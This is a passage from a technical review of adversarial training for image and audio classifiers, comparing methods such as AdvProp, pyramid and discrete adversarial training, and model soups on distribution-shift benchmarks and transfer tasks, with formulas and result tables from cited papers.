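Such a gain would fit the frequency results, because Moayeri and colleagues used the noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather, which includes fog. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues likewise report that adversarially trained networks have a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, but that networks trained with large perturbation budgets still score poorly on corrupted images.

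### When a spurious feature helps against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues' last experiment tested the reverse effect, whether a spurious feature can make an ordinary network harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, raising one colour channel by 0.25. Most images from the first five classes became redder, most from the other five became greener, and the rest got the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on images with the same tints. The networks were more accurate when the tint was a more reliable clue to the class, and this gain was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

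The linear model predicts this for a spurious feature with a large scale. The tint changes a colour channel by 64 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than an attacker with a typical budget of 8/255 can reverse. Changing the lighting had the same effect, and so did real backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned and tested networks on ImageNet-9 images, the networks gained accuracy from informative backgrounds, and in nearly all cases they gained more under attack. The experiments show that a large, stable clue can raise accuracy under attack even if it has nothing to do with the object. They also qualify the view that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, though Moayeri and colleagues accept that the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied may be a different kind of feature.

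Moayeri and colleagues state two limits of their theorem. First, it assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, such as an object and its background. In real images they can overlap, because an object's colour may be spurious while its outline is core, and both are in the same pixels. Second, the theorem covers adversarial training with the loss averaged over the whole distribution, not with a finite training set. This matters on ImageNet, where some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training seems to be due to limited data and imperfect methods. The derivation also assumes squared error, Gaussian inputs and a single layer of weights. It proves that a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness can exist, but measuring the size of any trade-off in a deep network requires experiments that control for accuracy.

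## Does weak adversarial training improve accuracy under shift?

Weak adversarial training improves accuracy on new photographs, mostly because it improves accuracy on photographs in general. "Weak" means that the attack budget is small or that clean images stay in the training mix, so the network keeps or improves its clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, networks trained this way score close to what their clean accuracy predicts, and at most about a point above that prediction on ImageNetV2. On noise, blur and other corruptions, they gain more than their clean accuracy explains, but those shifts are synthetic. Among natural image shifts, they clearly exceed the prediction only on renditions and sketches, and by a smaller margin than ordinary adversarially trained networks do.

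### AdvProp and its separate batch statistics

The best-known method is AdvProp, short for Adversarial Propagation. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, treat adversarial examples as extra training data and add their loss to the ordinary one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

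Cihang Xie also led the work on denoising blocks, but AdvProp is meant to raise clean accuracy.

Earlier attempts to train on this sum had lowered clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues blame batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales each feature h inside the network:

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and β. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones. In a half-and-half batch the layer subtracts 0.5 from both, which centres neither group. AdvProp avoids this with a second, auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers:

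1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD against the network, using the auxiliary layers, to make an adversarial copy of each image.
2. Pass the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial copies through the auxiliary ones, and add the two losses.
3. Update all the other weights, which both groups share, to lower the total.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers and classify every image with the main ones.

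The attack budget is between 1/255 and 4/255. Most of the experiments use EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks numbered B0 to B7 in order of size.

The separate layers matter a great deal for some networks. A ResNet-50 loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy with shared layers but gains 0.4 with AdvProp. A ResNet-200 loses 1.4 points with shared layers and gains 0.8 with AdvProp. EfficientNet-B7 gains 0.6 points even with shared layers, and 0.7 with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier work found only losses because it used weaker networks and a budget of 16/255.

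The gain also takes more computation. With a five-step attack, training on each image and its adversarial copy requires about seven times as much as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when AdvProp was limited to the computation of an ordinary training run, which allowed only 15 epochs, its accuracy fell sharply to 66.8%.

### AdvProp against AutoAugment

The testbed of Taori and colleagues includes EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment alone and with AutoAugment plus AdvProp, so comparing them isolates the effect of AdvProp. Each cell below gives the result for AutoAugment alone, then the result with AdvProp added.

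| Network | Clean accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average accuracy under corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.72 / 78.54 | −0.07 / −0.23 | 51.2 / 53.7 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 79.78 / 79.74 | +0.17 / −0.25 | 53.5 / 55.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.05 / 81.09 | +0.17 / +0.29 | 55.5 / 60.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.55 / 82.69 | +0.17 / +0.42 | 59.6 / 64.9 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.63 / 84.30 | +0.25 / +0.51 | 62.3 / 67.8 |
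| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.13 / 84.76 | +0.14 / +0.75 | 63.4 / 68.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.33 / 85.09 | +0.32 / +0.66 | 62.8 / 68.9 |

From B5 upwards, AdvProp raises both clean accuracy and ρ. Based on the ImageNetV2 line calculated earlier from Liu and colleagues' standard models, these increases amount to an estimated gain of 1.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, of which about 0.9 to 1.0 comes from higher clean accuracy. AdvProp therefore meets Taori and colleagues' requirement that ρ and τ both be positive. No network trained on adversarial images alone met this requirement on ImageNetV2.

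The part that clean accuracy doesn't explain is 0.3 to 0.6 points for these three networks, or 26 to 61 photographs in 10,000. This difference is smaller than the sampling error of a single score, but it may well be real. Two networks tested on the same photographs share much of that error, and the difference is positive for all five sizes from B3 to B7. It is negative for B1 and B2.

A gain on corruptions can come with little gain on new photographs. AdvProp barely changes EfficientNet-B3's clean accuracy and raises its accuracy under corruptions by 5.1 points, but it raises ρ on ImageNetV2 by only 0.12. The gain on corruptions doesn't require adversarial examples. A B7 trained with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, scores 69.1% under corruptions, slightly more than the AdvProp network, and its ρ on ImageNetV2 is +0.11.

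### AdvProp on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

AdvProp's most striking result on a natural shift is on ImageNet-A, where it raises EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. But among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, small gains in clean accuracy bring large gains on ImageNet-A. The last column below therefore estimates how an ordinary EfficientNet with the same clean accuracy as each AdvProp network would score. The estimates come from straight lines between neighbouring EfficientNet sizes, with the line from B6 to B7 extended for the two most accurate AdvProp networks. The data are from Xie and colleagues, who did not make this comparison.

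| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary / AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary | ImageNet-A, AdvProp | Expected at the AdvProp network's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.0 / 83.3 | 26.4% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 / 84.3 | 29.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2 / 84.8 | 34.5% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 37.7% | 44.7% | 45.2% |

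All four AdvProp networks score within 1.2 points of their expected ImageNet-A accuracy. Rounding alone could explain these differences, since a tenth of a point of clean accuracy corresponds to about one point on ImageNet-A in this range. An ordinary network with slightly higher clean accuracy should therefore gain as much on ImageNet-A as AdvProp does.

Models with shared batch-normalisation layers do worse. A B7 trained on the same mixture without AdvProp's auxiliary layers has almost the same clean accuracy (85.1%) but scores 40.4% on ImageNet-A, nearly four points less than expected.

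On ImageNet-R, the best AdvProp network reaches 57.8% accuracy, with a ρ of +7.5. That is far above the trend, though only a third of the +22.7 for the best network with denoising blocks. The AdvProp network is still more accurate on renditions because its clean accuracy is much higher.

### Perturbations at several scales

AdvProp's trick does not carry over directly to vision transformers, which have no batch-normalisation layers. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. They reasoned that an attacker free to change every pixel separately by a large amount can destroy the object, whereas a change in brightness can alter every pixel a lot and leave the object recognisable. Their attack therefore combines large, coarse changes with small, fine ones:

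$$x^{a}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\cdot \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_s}(\delta_s)\Big),\qquad m_{32}=20,\; m_{16}=10,\; m_1=1$$

At scale 32, all the pixels in a 32-by-32 square must change by the same amount in each colour, so on a 224-by-224 image the attacker chooses only 147 numbers. At scale 16 the attacker chooses 588, and at scale 1 it chooses one for each of the 150,528 colour values. The base budget of 6/255 is multiplied by 20 at scale 32, by 10 at scale 16 and by 1 at scale 1, which allows changes of up to 120, 60 and 6 of the 255 brightness steps. This l∞ budget is much larger than 4/255, so the method counts as weak only because it also trains on clean images.

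The attack's target label and the dropout pattern also affect the result. The attack pushes each image towards a random wrong label, because the network learned to recognise attacks that simply raised the loss on the true label. The network applies the same dropout pattern to an image and its adversarial copy, which Herrmann and colleagues call matched dropout.

The table shows their results for a ViT-B whose ordinary training already includes heavy augmentation. The last column is calculated from the ordinary network's scores and the rise in clean accuracy, using the slopes of the earlier lines for ImageNetV2 (0.92) and ObjectNet (1.31). For ImageNet-R, the slope is 1.8, taken from the line between the standard VGG19 and ResNet-152 in Liu and colleagues' tables, and is only a rough guide.

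| Test set | Ordinary training | Random pyramid noise | Pixel attack, 4/255 | Pyramid attack | Expected for the pyramid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 81.7% | n/a |
| ImageNetV2 | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| ObjectNet | 29.3% | 29.4% | 30.1% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 17.5% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 23.0% | n/a |
| ImageNet-R | 38.2% | 39.8% | 45.4% | 47.7% | 43.3% |
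| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.1% | 30.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | n/a |

On ObjectNet, the higher clean accuracy explains nearly all of the gain. On ImageNetV2, it leaves one point unexplained. But the ordinary ViT-B is about 0.9 points below the trend line without pyramid training, so pyramid training only moves it from slightly below the line to slightly above (a ρ of about +0.2). On ImageNet-A, the model gains about three points for each point of clean accuracy. Ordinary EfficientNets of similar accuracy gain more than that when they are made larger.

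On the renditions in ImageNet-R, by contrast, pyramid training is 4.4 points above the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy, and training with the plain pixel attack is 5.8 points above its predicted 39.6%. Most of the benefit on renditions therefore comes from small pixel perturbations, and the coarse scales mainly add clean accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K shrinks the benefit. With that pretraining and a larger input size, the pixel attack raises ImageNet-R accuracy by 2.1 points instead of 7.2.

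*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) tested a cheaper version. It keeps a single pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset and updates it with gradients that training computes anyway:

1. Add the current perturbation to every image in the batch.
2. Compute the loss on the clean and the perturbed images, and update the network's weights to lower it.
3. Use the same backward pass to move the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the loss.

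This raised clean accuracy by up to 2.0 points from a baseline of 72.9%, while a one-step rerun of the original method gained 0.6 points and took 36.5 hours of training instead of 26.6. From a baseline of 79.8%, the universal version gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The two baselines nearly match the accuracies of Herrmann and colleagues' plain and heavily augmented ViTs, so they probably differ in how much augmentation they used. If so, other augmentation can provide much of the clean accuracy that an adversarial perturbation adds.

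### Perturbing an image's code

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) moves the attack from pixels to a compressed description of the image. It uses VQGAN, an image-generating network whose encoder turns a photograph into a grid of vectors v. A quantiser then replaces each vector with the nearest entry z in a learned codebook:

$$v_{\mathsf q}=\arg\min_{z_k\in\mathcal{Z}}\|v_{ij}-z_k\|$$

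A decoder turns the codebook entries back into an image, and discrete adversarial training searches for pixel changes that make this reconstructed image hard to classify. A tiny pixel change can push a vector closer to a different entry and so replace a whole patch of texture. This makes the training images more varied than those inside an lp ball.

The codebook improves accuracy on renditions even without adversarial attacks, so any gain there from this method needs to be compared with a control that uses the codebook without the attacks. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) provides this control by feeding vision transformers the VQGAN codes of unattacked images.

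| Input to the transformer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.7% | 67.3% | 28.7% | 16.9% | 38.2% | 28.6% |
| VQGAN codes only | 78.7% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 48.8% | 39.1% |
| Pixels and codes | 79.5% | 68.1% | 30.6% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 34.6% |

With codes alone, clean accuracy is unchanged, but accuracy rises by more than ten points on both renditions and sketches and falls slightly on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Adversarial training produces the same pattern, and the most likely reason is also the same, since the codes discard fine texture. To show that the adversarial part helps, a network would have to be more accurate than one trained on unattacked reconstructions.

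### Small budgets and nearby distributions

The simplest form of weak adversarial training is PGD training with a small, carefully chosen ε and no extra layers, scales or codes. According to *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2021 that this gives competitive accuracy on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The gain depends on the choice of norm and budget. These corruptions are synthetic shifts, and AdvProp's EfficientNet-B3 is a reason not to assume that the result extends to natural ones.

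A theoretical argument seems to promise more. Suppose every image in the shifted data is a training-distribution image with the same label, moved by at most ε. Each shifted image is then one of the points that the inner maximisation already considered, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shifted}}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

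Low adversarial loss therefore guarantees low loss under the shift. In 2021, Yi and colleagues proved similar results for distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. This is roughly the average distance images must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They also argued that robust pretraining gives a better starting point for later tasks whose data shift.

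The guarantee is useful only if the shifted data are that close, and new photographs lie far outside even the usual lp balls. The inequality therefore can't explain gains on renditions, and the theory gives no reason to expect gains on ObjectNet.

In 2022 Qixun Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using DomainBed, a benchmark that trains a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests it on a kind it has not seen. Adversarial training with a separate perturbation for each image gave limited accuracy gains and coped only with small perturbations. Training with perturbations that shared a simple structure coped better with large ones. The team therefore proposed two versions that use low-rank perturbations, in which a few row and column patterns generate the whole change, and reported better results than with ordinary training. Like the coarse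 squares in pyramid training, these perturbations rest on the idea that large changes are useful if they are simple enough to leave the object intact.

### All the methods in one set-up

Comparisons between papers mix the effect of a method with differences in the training recipe. Croce and colleagues trained ViT-B networks with one recipe, which includes 300 epochs and several strong augmentations, and varied only the method. They also proposed one of their own, a robust model soup, which is a weighted sum of the parameters of several networks:

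$$\theta^{w}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks normally produces a network that doesn't work, so Croce and colleagues started from one network trained against l∞ attacks at 4/255 and fine-tuned three copies of it, one against l2 attacks, one against l1 attacks and one on clean images. They then tried 460 combinations of the four networks, with weights from −0.4 to 1.4, and chose the best using 1,000 labelled images from each shifted test set (all 1,280 for the cue-conflict images).

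The table includes a network with masked-autoencoder (MAE) pretraining, a self-supervised method similar to SimMIM that involves no attacks. The "excess" columns are calculated as accuracy minus what the network's clean accuracy predicts, starting from the ordinary network and using the slopes of 0.92 and 1.8 from above.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2 | Excess | ImageNet-R | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
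| Ordinary | 82.6% | 71.4% | 0 | 47.9% | 0 |
| MAE pretraining | 83.1% | 72.8% | +0.8 | 49.3% | −0.1 |
| AdvProp | 83.4% | 73.2% | +0.8 | 53.0% | +2.7 |
| Pyramid | 83.1% | 72.5% | +0.5 | 51.8% | +2.3 |
| Single soup | 82.5% | 72.0% | +0.8 | 53.8% | +6.4 |
| l∞ attacks at 4/255 | 76.9% | 64.8% | +0.6 | 55.8% | +23.2 |

On ImageNetV2, every method, including MAE pretraining, has an excess of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The ordinary network is probably a slightly unlucky baseline, and there is no sign of a benefit specific to adversarial examples. The ImageNet-A results also suggest no such benefit, since AdvProp raises accuracy from 28.0% to 34.8% but MAE pretraining raises it to 37.9%.

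On ImageNet-R, MAE pretraining is on the trend and all the methods that use attacks are above it, with the most adversarially trained networks furthest above. AdvProp and pyramid training lose no clean accuracy and are two or three points above the trend. The network trained only on l∞ attacks loses six points of clean accuracy but is 23 points above the trend, and it is the most accurate network in the table on renditions. For a large, well-trained ViT, the gain on renditions from full adversarial training is therefore worth the lost clean accuracy, but the same network loses 6.6 points on ImageNetV2.

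Pyramid training improves clean accuracy by only 0.5 points here, compared with 1.8 in Herrmann and colleagues' paper. The training recipe is a likely reason, since the baseline here is already 2.7 points better. AdvProp also beats pyramid training on all eight test sets. Herrmann and colleagues had considered AdvProp unsuitable for vision transformers, but Croce and colleagues adapted it by giving the transformer two sets of normalisation layers.

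The "single soup" is the combination with the best average over all the test sets. Choosing a soup separately for each test set gives better results, 38.3% on ImageNet-A and 56.4% on ImageNet-R, but this is adaptation to a known shift rather than robustness to an unknown one. The method needs labelled examples from the new source, although about 100 are enough to choose a good soup.

In the best soups for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the network fine-tuned on clean images has a weight of 0.8 or 1, and the robust networks contribute little. For renditions, sketches and cue-conflict images, the l∞-trained network matters most. On cue-conflict images, the clean network's weight is −0.4, the lowest value the search allowed, so the best soups subtract part of that network. Croce and colleagues suggest that this removes some of the texture bias.

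### Why a small epsilon can act as data augmentation

When ε is small, the loss is nearly linear inside the ball, and the inner maximisation has a simple approximate answer for an l∞ attack:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

When the perturbations are small, training on clean and adversarial images together is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. The penalty discourages a common form of overfitting, in which the network fits each training photograph with a function that changes sharply around it.

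Random noise has a much weaker effect. To first order, its average effect on the loss is zero, because some changes raise the loss and others lower it. If all 150,528 gradient entries have the same size, moving every value by ε in the worst direction raises the loss about 388 (√150,528) times as much as moving each value by ε in a random direction typically changes it. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found in their controls that random pixel noise lowered their ViT-B's clean accuracy by 0.2 points, while the pixel attack raised it by 0.5.

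A small ε also leaves most of the useful but fragile patterns in place. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, an attack of 0.06 reverses all the weak features. An attack of 0.01 only lowers their mean from 0.03 to 0.02, so their average still gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The single strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a network trained against this attack gains no accuracy by giving up the weak ones. The strong feature becomes the better choice only when ε passes about 0.014.

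Weak adversarial training therefore helps by reducing overfitting and hurts by discarding useful features, and which effect is larger depends on the network. AdvProp gains at most 0.4 points on EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 on larger ones, which have more capacity to overfit. Larger networks also do best with larger perturbation budgets. B0's accuracy falls from 77.6% at 1/255 to 77.1% at 4/255, slightly below the 77.3% it reaches with ordinary training, while B7's rises from 85.0% at 1/255 to 85.2% at 4/255 and 85.3% at 6/255. If the benefit comes mostly from less overfitting, it should also shrink as other augmentation gets stronger, and the two pyramid results with better baselines fit that.

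On this account, weak adversarial training should improve accuracy under shift only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicts, as a better architecture does. The exception for renditions needs the separate explanation based on texture, because even a small penalty on sensitivity to pixels mainly discourages the use of fine detail.

### Field recordings of birds

The largest recent claim of improvement under natural shifts comes from audio classification. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) uses BirdSet, a benchmark whose training recordings mostly feature one bird at close range. The test recordings come from fixed microphones in the field, where several species may call at once over wind or traffic. Microphones, habitats and background noise differ between the training and test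 sets, and nobody has altered the recordings to test robustness.

The networks classify spectrograms, which are images of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, so pixel attacks carry over directly. Heinrich and colleagues compared two of them. An output-space attack raises the classification loss, as PGD does on photographs. An embedding-space attack ignores the labels and changes the network's internal representation f_b as much as possible:

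$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{D}\big(f_b(x+\delta),\,f_b(x)\big)$$

Here 𝒟 measures dissimilarity, such as the cosine distance. Both versions build on TRADES, which keeps the clean loss in the objective. They also perturb the network's weights during training, which is known to improve robust networks on unseen data. The two architectures were a ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned prototypes to explain its predictions. Ordinary training used the same preprocessing, augmentation, loss and optimiser.

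Output-space training raised class mean average precision on unattacked field recordings by up to 10.5% compared with ordinary training, and embedding-space training raised it by up to 7.9%. This metric measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. The gains are relative, so a 10.5% gain would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.33. In the terms used for ImageNet, this is a positive τ. There is no trend fitted to many ordinary networks from which to calculate ρ, so part of the gain could come from the network being better at recognising birds in general.

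The result may be better than on most photographs because of the kind of shift. A different microphone or a windy background adds diffuse changes across a spectrogram, similar to the noise that adversarially trained image networks tolerate well. Spectrograms have no close counterpart to a new viewpoint or a new background object in a photograph. Perturbing the weights may also contribute, independently of the attacks on the input. Comparing the effects of weight perturbation and input attacks, and fitting a trend for ordinary networks on BirdSet, would show how much of the gain comes from adversarial training.

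## Do adversarially trained models transfer better to new tasks?

Adversarially trained ImageNet networks often transfer better than ordinary ones to tasks with small, blurry images, especially when labels are scarce. On sharp photographs, networks trained with a tiny attack budget transfer about as well as ordinary ones, and those trained with the usual budgets transfer worse. Better transfer doesn't mean better accuracy under natural shift. Transfer retrains at least part of the network on labelled images from the new task, whereas a network tested under natural shift is not retrained. Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s that transfer well score roughly 13 to 25 percentage points below an ordinary one on ImageNetV2.

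### Twelve target tasks

Salman and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the two wide ResNet-50s) on twelve image classification tasks. They transferred each network in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer replaces the pretrained network's last layer and trains only the new layer on the target task. Full-network transfer starts from the same weights but updates all of them. Both use unperturbed target images. For each task, the team chose the best architecture and budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

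The first three numeric columns below are for a ResNet-50 with fixed features, with the best l2 budget in brackets. The last two give the main result, the score of the best adversarially trained network of any architecture minus that of the best ordinary one.

| Target task | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Best adversarially trained | l2 budget 3 | Headline gain, fixed features | Headline gain, full network |
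|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 (3) | 94.8 | +14.2 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 79.4 (3) | 79.4 | +21.1 | +3.0 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 41.8 (1) | 39.3 | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 47.3 (0.5) | 40.3 | +6.8 | 0.0 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0 | 91.1 (1) | 87.4 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.2 | 82.5 (0.05) | 75.4 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4 | 49.2 (0.1) | 37.1 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
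| Food | 65.5 | 66.0 (0.05) | 58.9 | +3.6 | +0.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.7 | 54.8 (0.01) | 49.3 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Textures | 68.1 | 70.2 (0.01) | 59.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 91.3 (0.1) | 86.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.3 (0.03) | 82.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The gains on the two CIFAR datasets are very large with fixed features. Fine-tuning the whole network shrinks them, presumably because the ordinary network can then learn the features it lacked. On the other datasets the gains are modest, and the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the usual l2 budget of 3 does worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on nine of the twelve tasks. On bird species it is more than eleven points worse.

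Some of the reported gain may not come from robustness. In Salman and colleagues' detailed tables, the widest network has the best fixed-feature score among the adversarially trained models on every task. On nine of the ten tasks other than CIFAR, it gets that score at a budget of 0.05 or less. Training at a budget of 0.01 raises the widest network's accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 43.8% on aircraft, even though an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. At the same budget, the other three architectures change by −1.6 to +2.5 points on CIFAR-10. I would expect a real effect of robustness to grow gradually with the budget, as it does in those three, so the normally trained version of the widest network was probably an unusually weak baseline for some other reason.

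The CIFAR gains are different, since they appear in all four architectures and grow steadily with the budget.

### Blurry targets

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so Salman and colleagues enlarged them to feed them to an ImageNet network. This spreads each original pixel over about fifty pixels. The enlarged images have no fine detail, so a network loses no information by ignoring it.

They illustrate the opposite case with a toy task in which one pixel determines the class, taking the value δ for one class and 0 for the other. An ordinary network can learn this however small δ is. A network trained to ignore changes of size ε will treat the two classes as the same when δ is below ε. Target tasks with finer distinctions therefore need a smaller ε.

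To test this, they shrank the images of all twelve tasks to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the experiment. With fixed features, the ResNet-50 trained at a budget of 3 now beat the ordinary one on all twelve. It scored 78.3% against 66.7% on flowers and 69.4% against 54.0% on pets, where it had lost by 4.8 and 8.4 points with the original photographs. Image resolution is only a rough stand-in for how fine the distinctions are, as Salman and colleagues say, but the reversal is consistent and large. It also matches earlier evidence that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies.

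### Transfer with few labels

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, tested how the benefit of adversarial training depends on the number of labelled target images, which they varied from 100 to the full training set. They fine-tuned 14,400 copies of four public ResNet-50s on six datasets. One of the four was trained ordinarily and three were trained adversarially (l2 budget 3, and l∞ budgets 4/255 and 8/255). They also varied how much of the network they retrained. Retraining the last layer plus one or three blocks of layers worked better than retraining the last layer alone or with nine blocks.

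The table gives test accuracy after retraining three blocks, first for the ordinary network and then for the one adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Labelled images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5 / 51.9 | 23.5 / 37.9 | 34.3 / 51.8 | 66.1 / 71.8 |
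| 400 | 66.8 / 71.7 | 37.3 / 62.0 | 52.5 / 71.7 | 78.8 / 82.1 |
| 1,600 | 79.7 / 83.8 | 62.1 / 77.8 | 74.1 / 85.0 | 85.4 / 87.6 |
| 12,800 | 92.0 / 93.2 | 88.7 / 92.9 | 94.3 / 96.2 | 91.6 / 92.1 |
| All | 95.4 / 95.9 | 95.3 / 96.0 | 98.1 / 98.4 | 94.5 / 94.7 |

Across six datasets and ten training-set sizes, the l2-trained network does better in 59 of 60 comparisons. The advantage is largest on SVHN, at nearly 25 points with 400 labels, and falls below one point on every dataset when all the labels are used. With that many labels, it is doubtful that pretraining helps on some of these tasks, because a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reaches 96.5% on SVHN and 99.0% on KMNIST.

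All six datasets have lower resolution than ImageNet, so Utrera and colleagues enlarged every image. Salman and colleagues found adversarial training most useful under these conditions. The few-label result is therefore well established for small images but largely untested for detailed ones in these experiments. Even with small images, a large perturbation budget can make the network less accurate than an ordinary one. With 6,400 labels on CIFAR-100, the network trained at 8/255 scores 60.8%, below the ordinary network's 62.3%.

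An earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues reported that an ImageNet network adversarially trained under the l∞ norm transferred worse to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues reply that their l2-trained network transfers better than an ordinary one. But the choice of norm doesn't fully explain the difference, because their own l∞ network, trained at 4/255, also transfers better than the ordinary one to both datasets.

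### Why a less accurate network can transfer better

These results were surprising because networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually transfer better to downstream tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found this in 2019, both with fixed features and with full fine-tuning, and Salman and colleagues build on their work. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so it would be expected to hurt transfer.

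Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy. They tested this with six architectures, all adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3. ImageNet accuracy predicts these networks' CIFAR-10 accuracy after full fine-tuning with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for ordinary versions of the same six. So Kornblith and colleagues' rule holds again once robustness is fixed. The support is weaker on other tasks. Of the seven target datasets Salman and colleagues list, R² is higher for the adversarially trained networks on three and lower on four, and each estimate rests on only six networks.

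The paper's tables can also be used to check the other half of the proposal, that robustness helps at equal accuracy. Like effective robustness, this check compares models while controlling for accuracy. The widest network trained at a budget of 3 has 69.7% clean accuracy, and an ordinary ResNet-18 has 69.8%. With fixed features, the adversarially trained network transfers better on seven tasks and worse on five. It scores 20 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 26 higher on CIFAR-100, but 6 lower on textures, 6 lower on bird species and 4 lower on flowers. The losses are mostly on tasks where one would expect fine detail to matter. The adversarially trained network is also far larger, which may favour it.

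A second group of explanations concerns the features the networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues' view that robust networks drop brittle patterns suggests that the remaining features may be more general. Utrera and colleagues looked for evidence of this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected the prediction on a given test image. After both networks trained on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image shared the test image's label in 78.6% of cases for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. A network that already groups images by class would need fewer labels to learn the classes, which fits the pattern in the table.

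Reduced reliance on texture isn't enough to explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues also transferred networks that rely little on texture because they were trained on stylised images, and the adversarially trained networks did better on every task tested.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, give a mathematical model in which adversarial training finds better features. It has many source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 or −1. An input in task t is

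$$x = y\,\mu_t + \eta, \qquad \mu_t = B\,a_t$$

where η is noise, B is a small set of directions that all the tasks share, and a_t is particular to the task. The aim is to recover B from the source tasks, so that the target task needs only enough labels to learn its own a.

Ordinary training on one task, with their linear loss and weights β of length at most 1, gives a vector of length 1 that points along the average of y times x. Write μ̂_t for that average. An l2 attack adds a penalty, so training becomes

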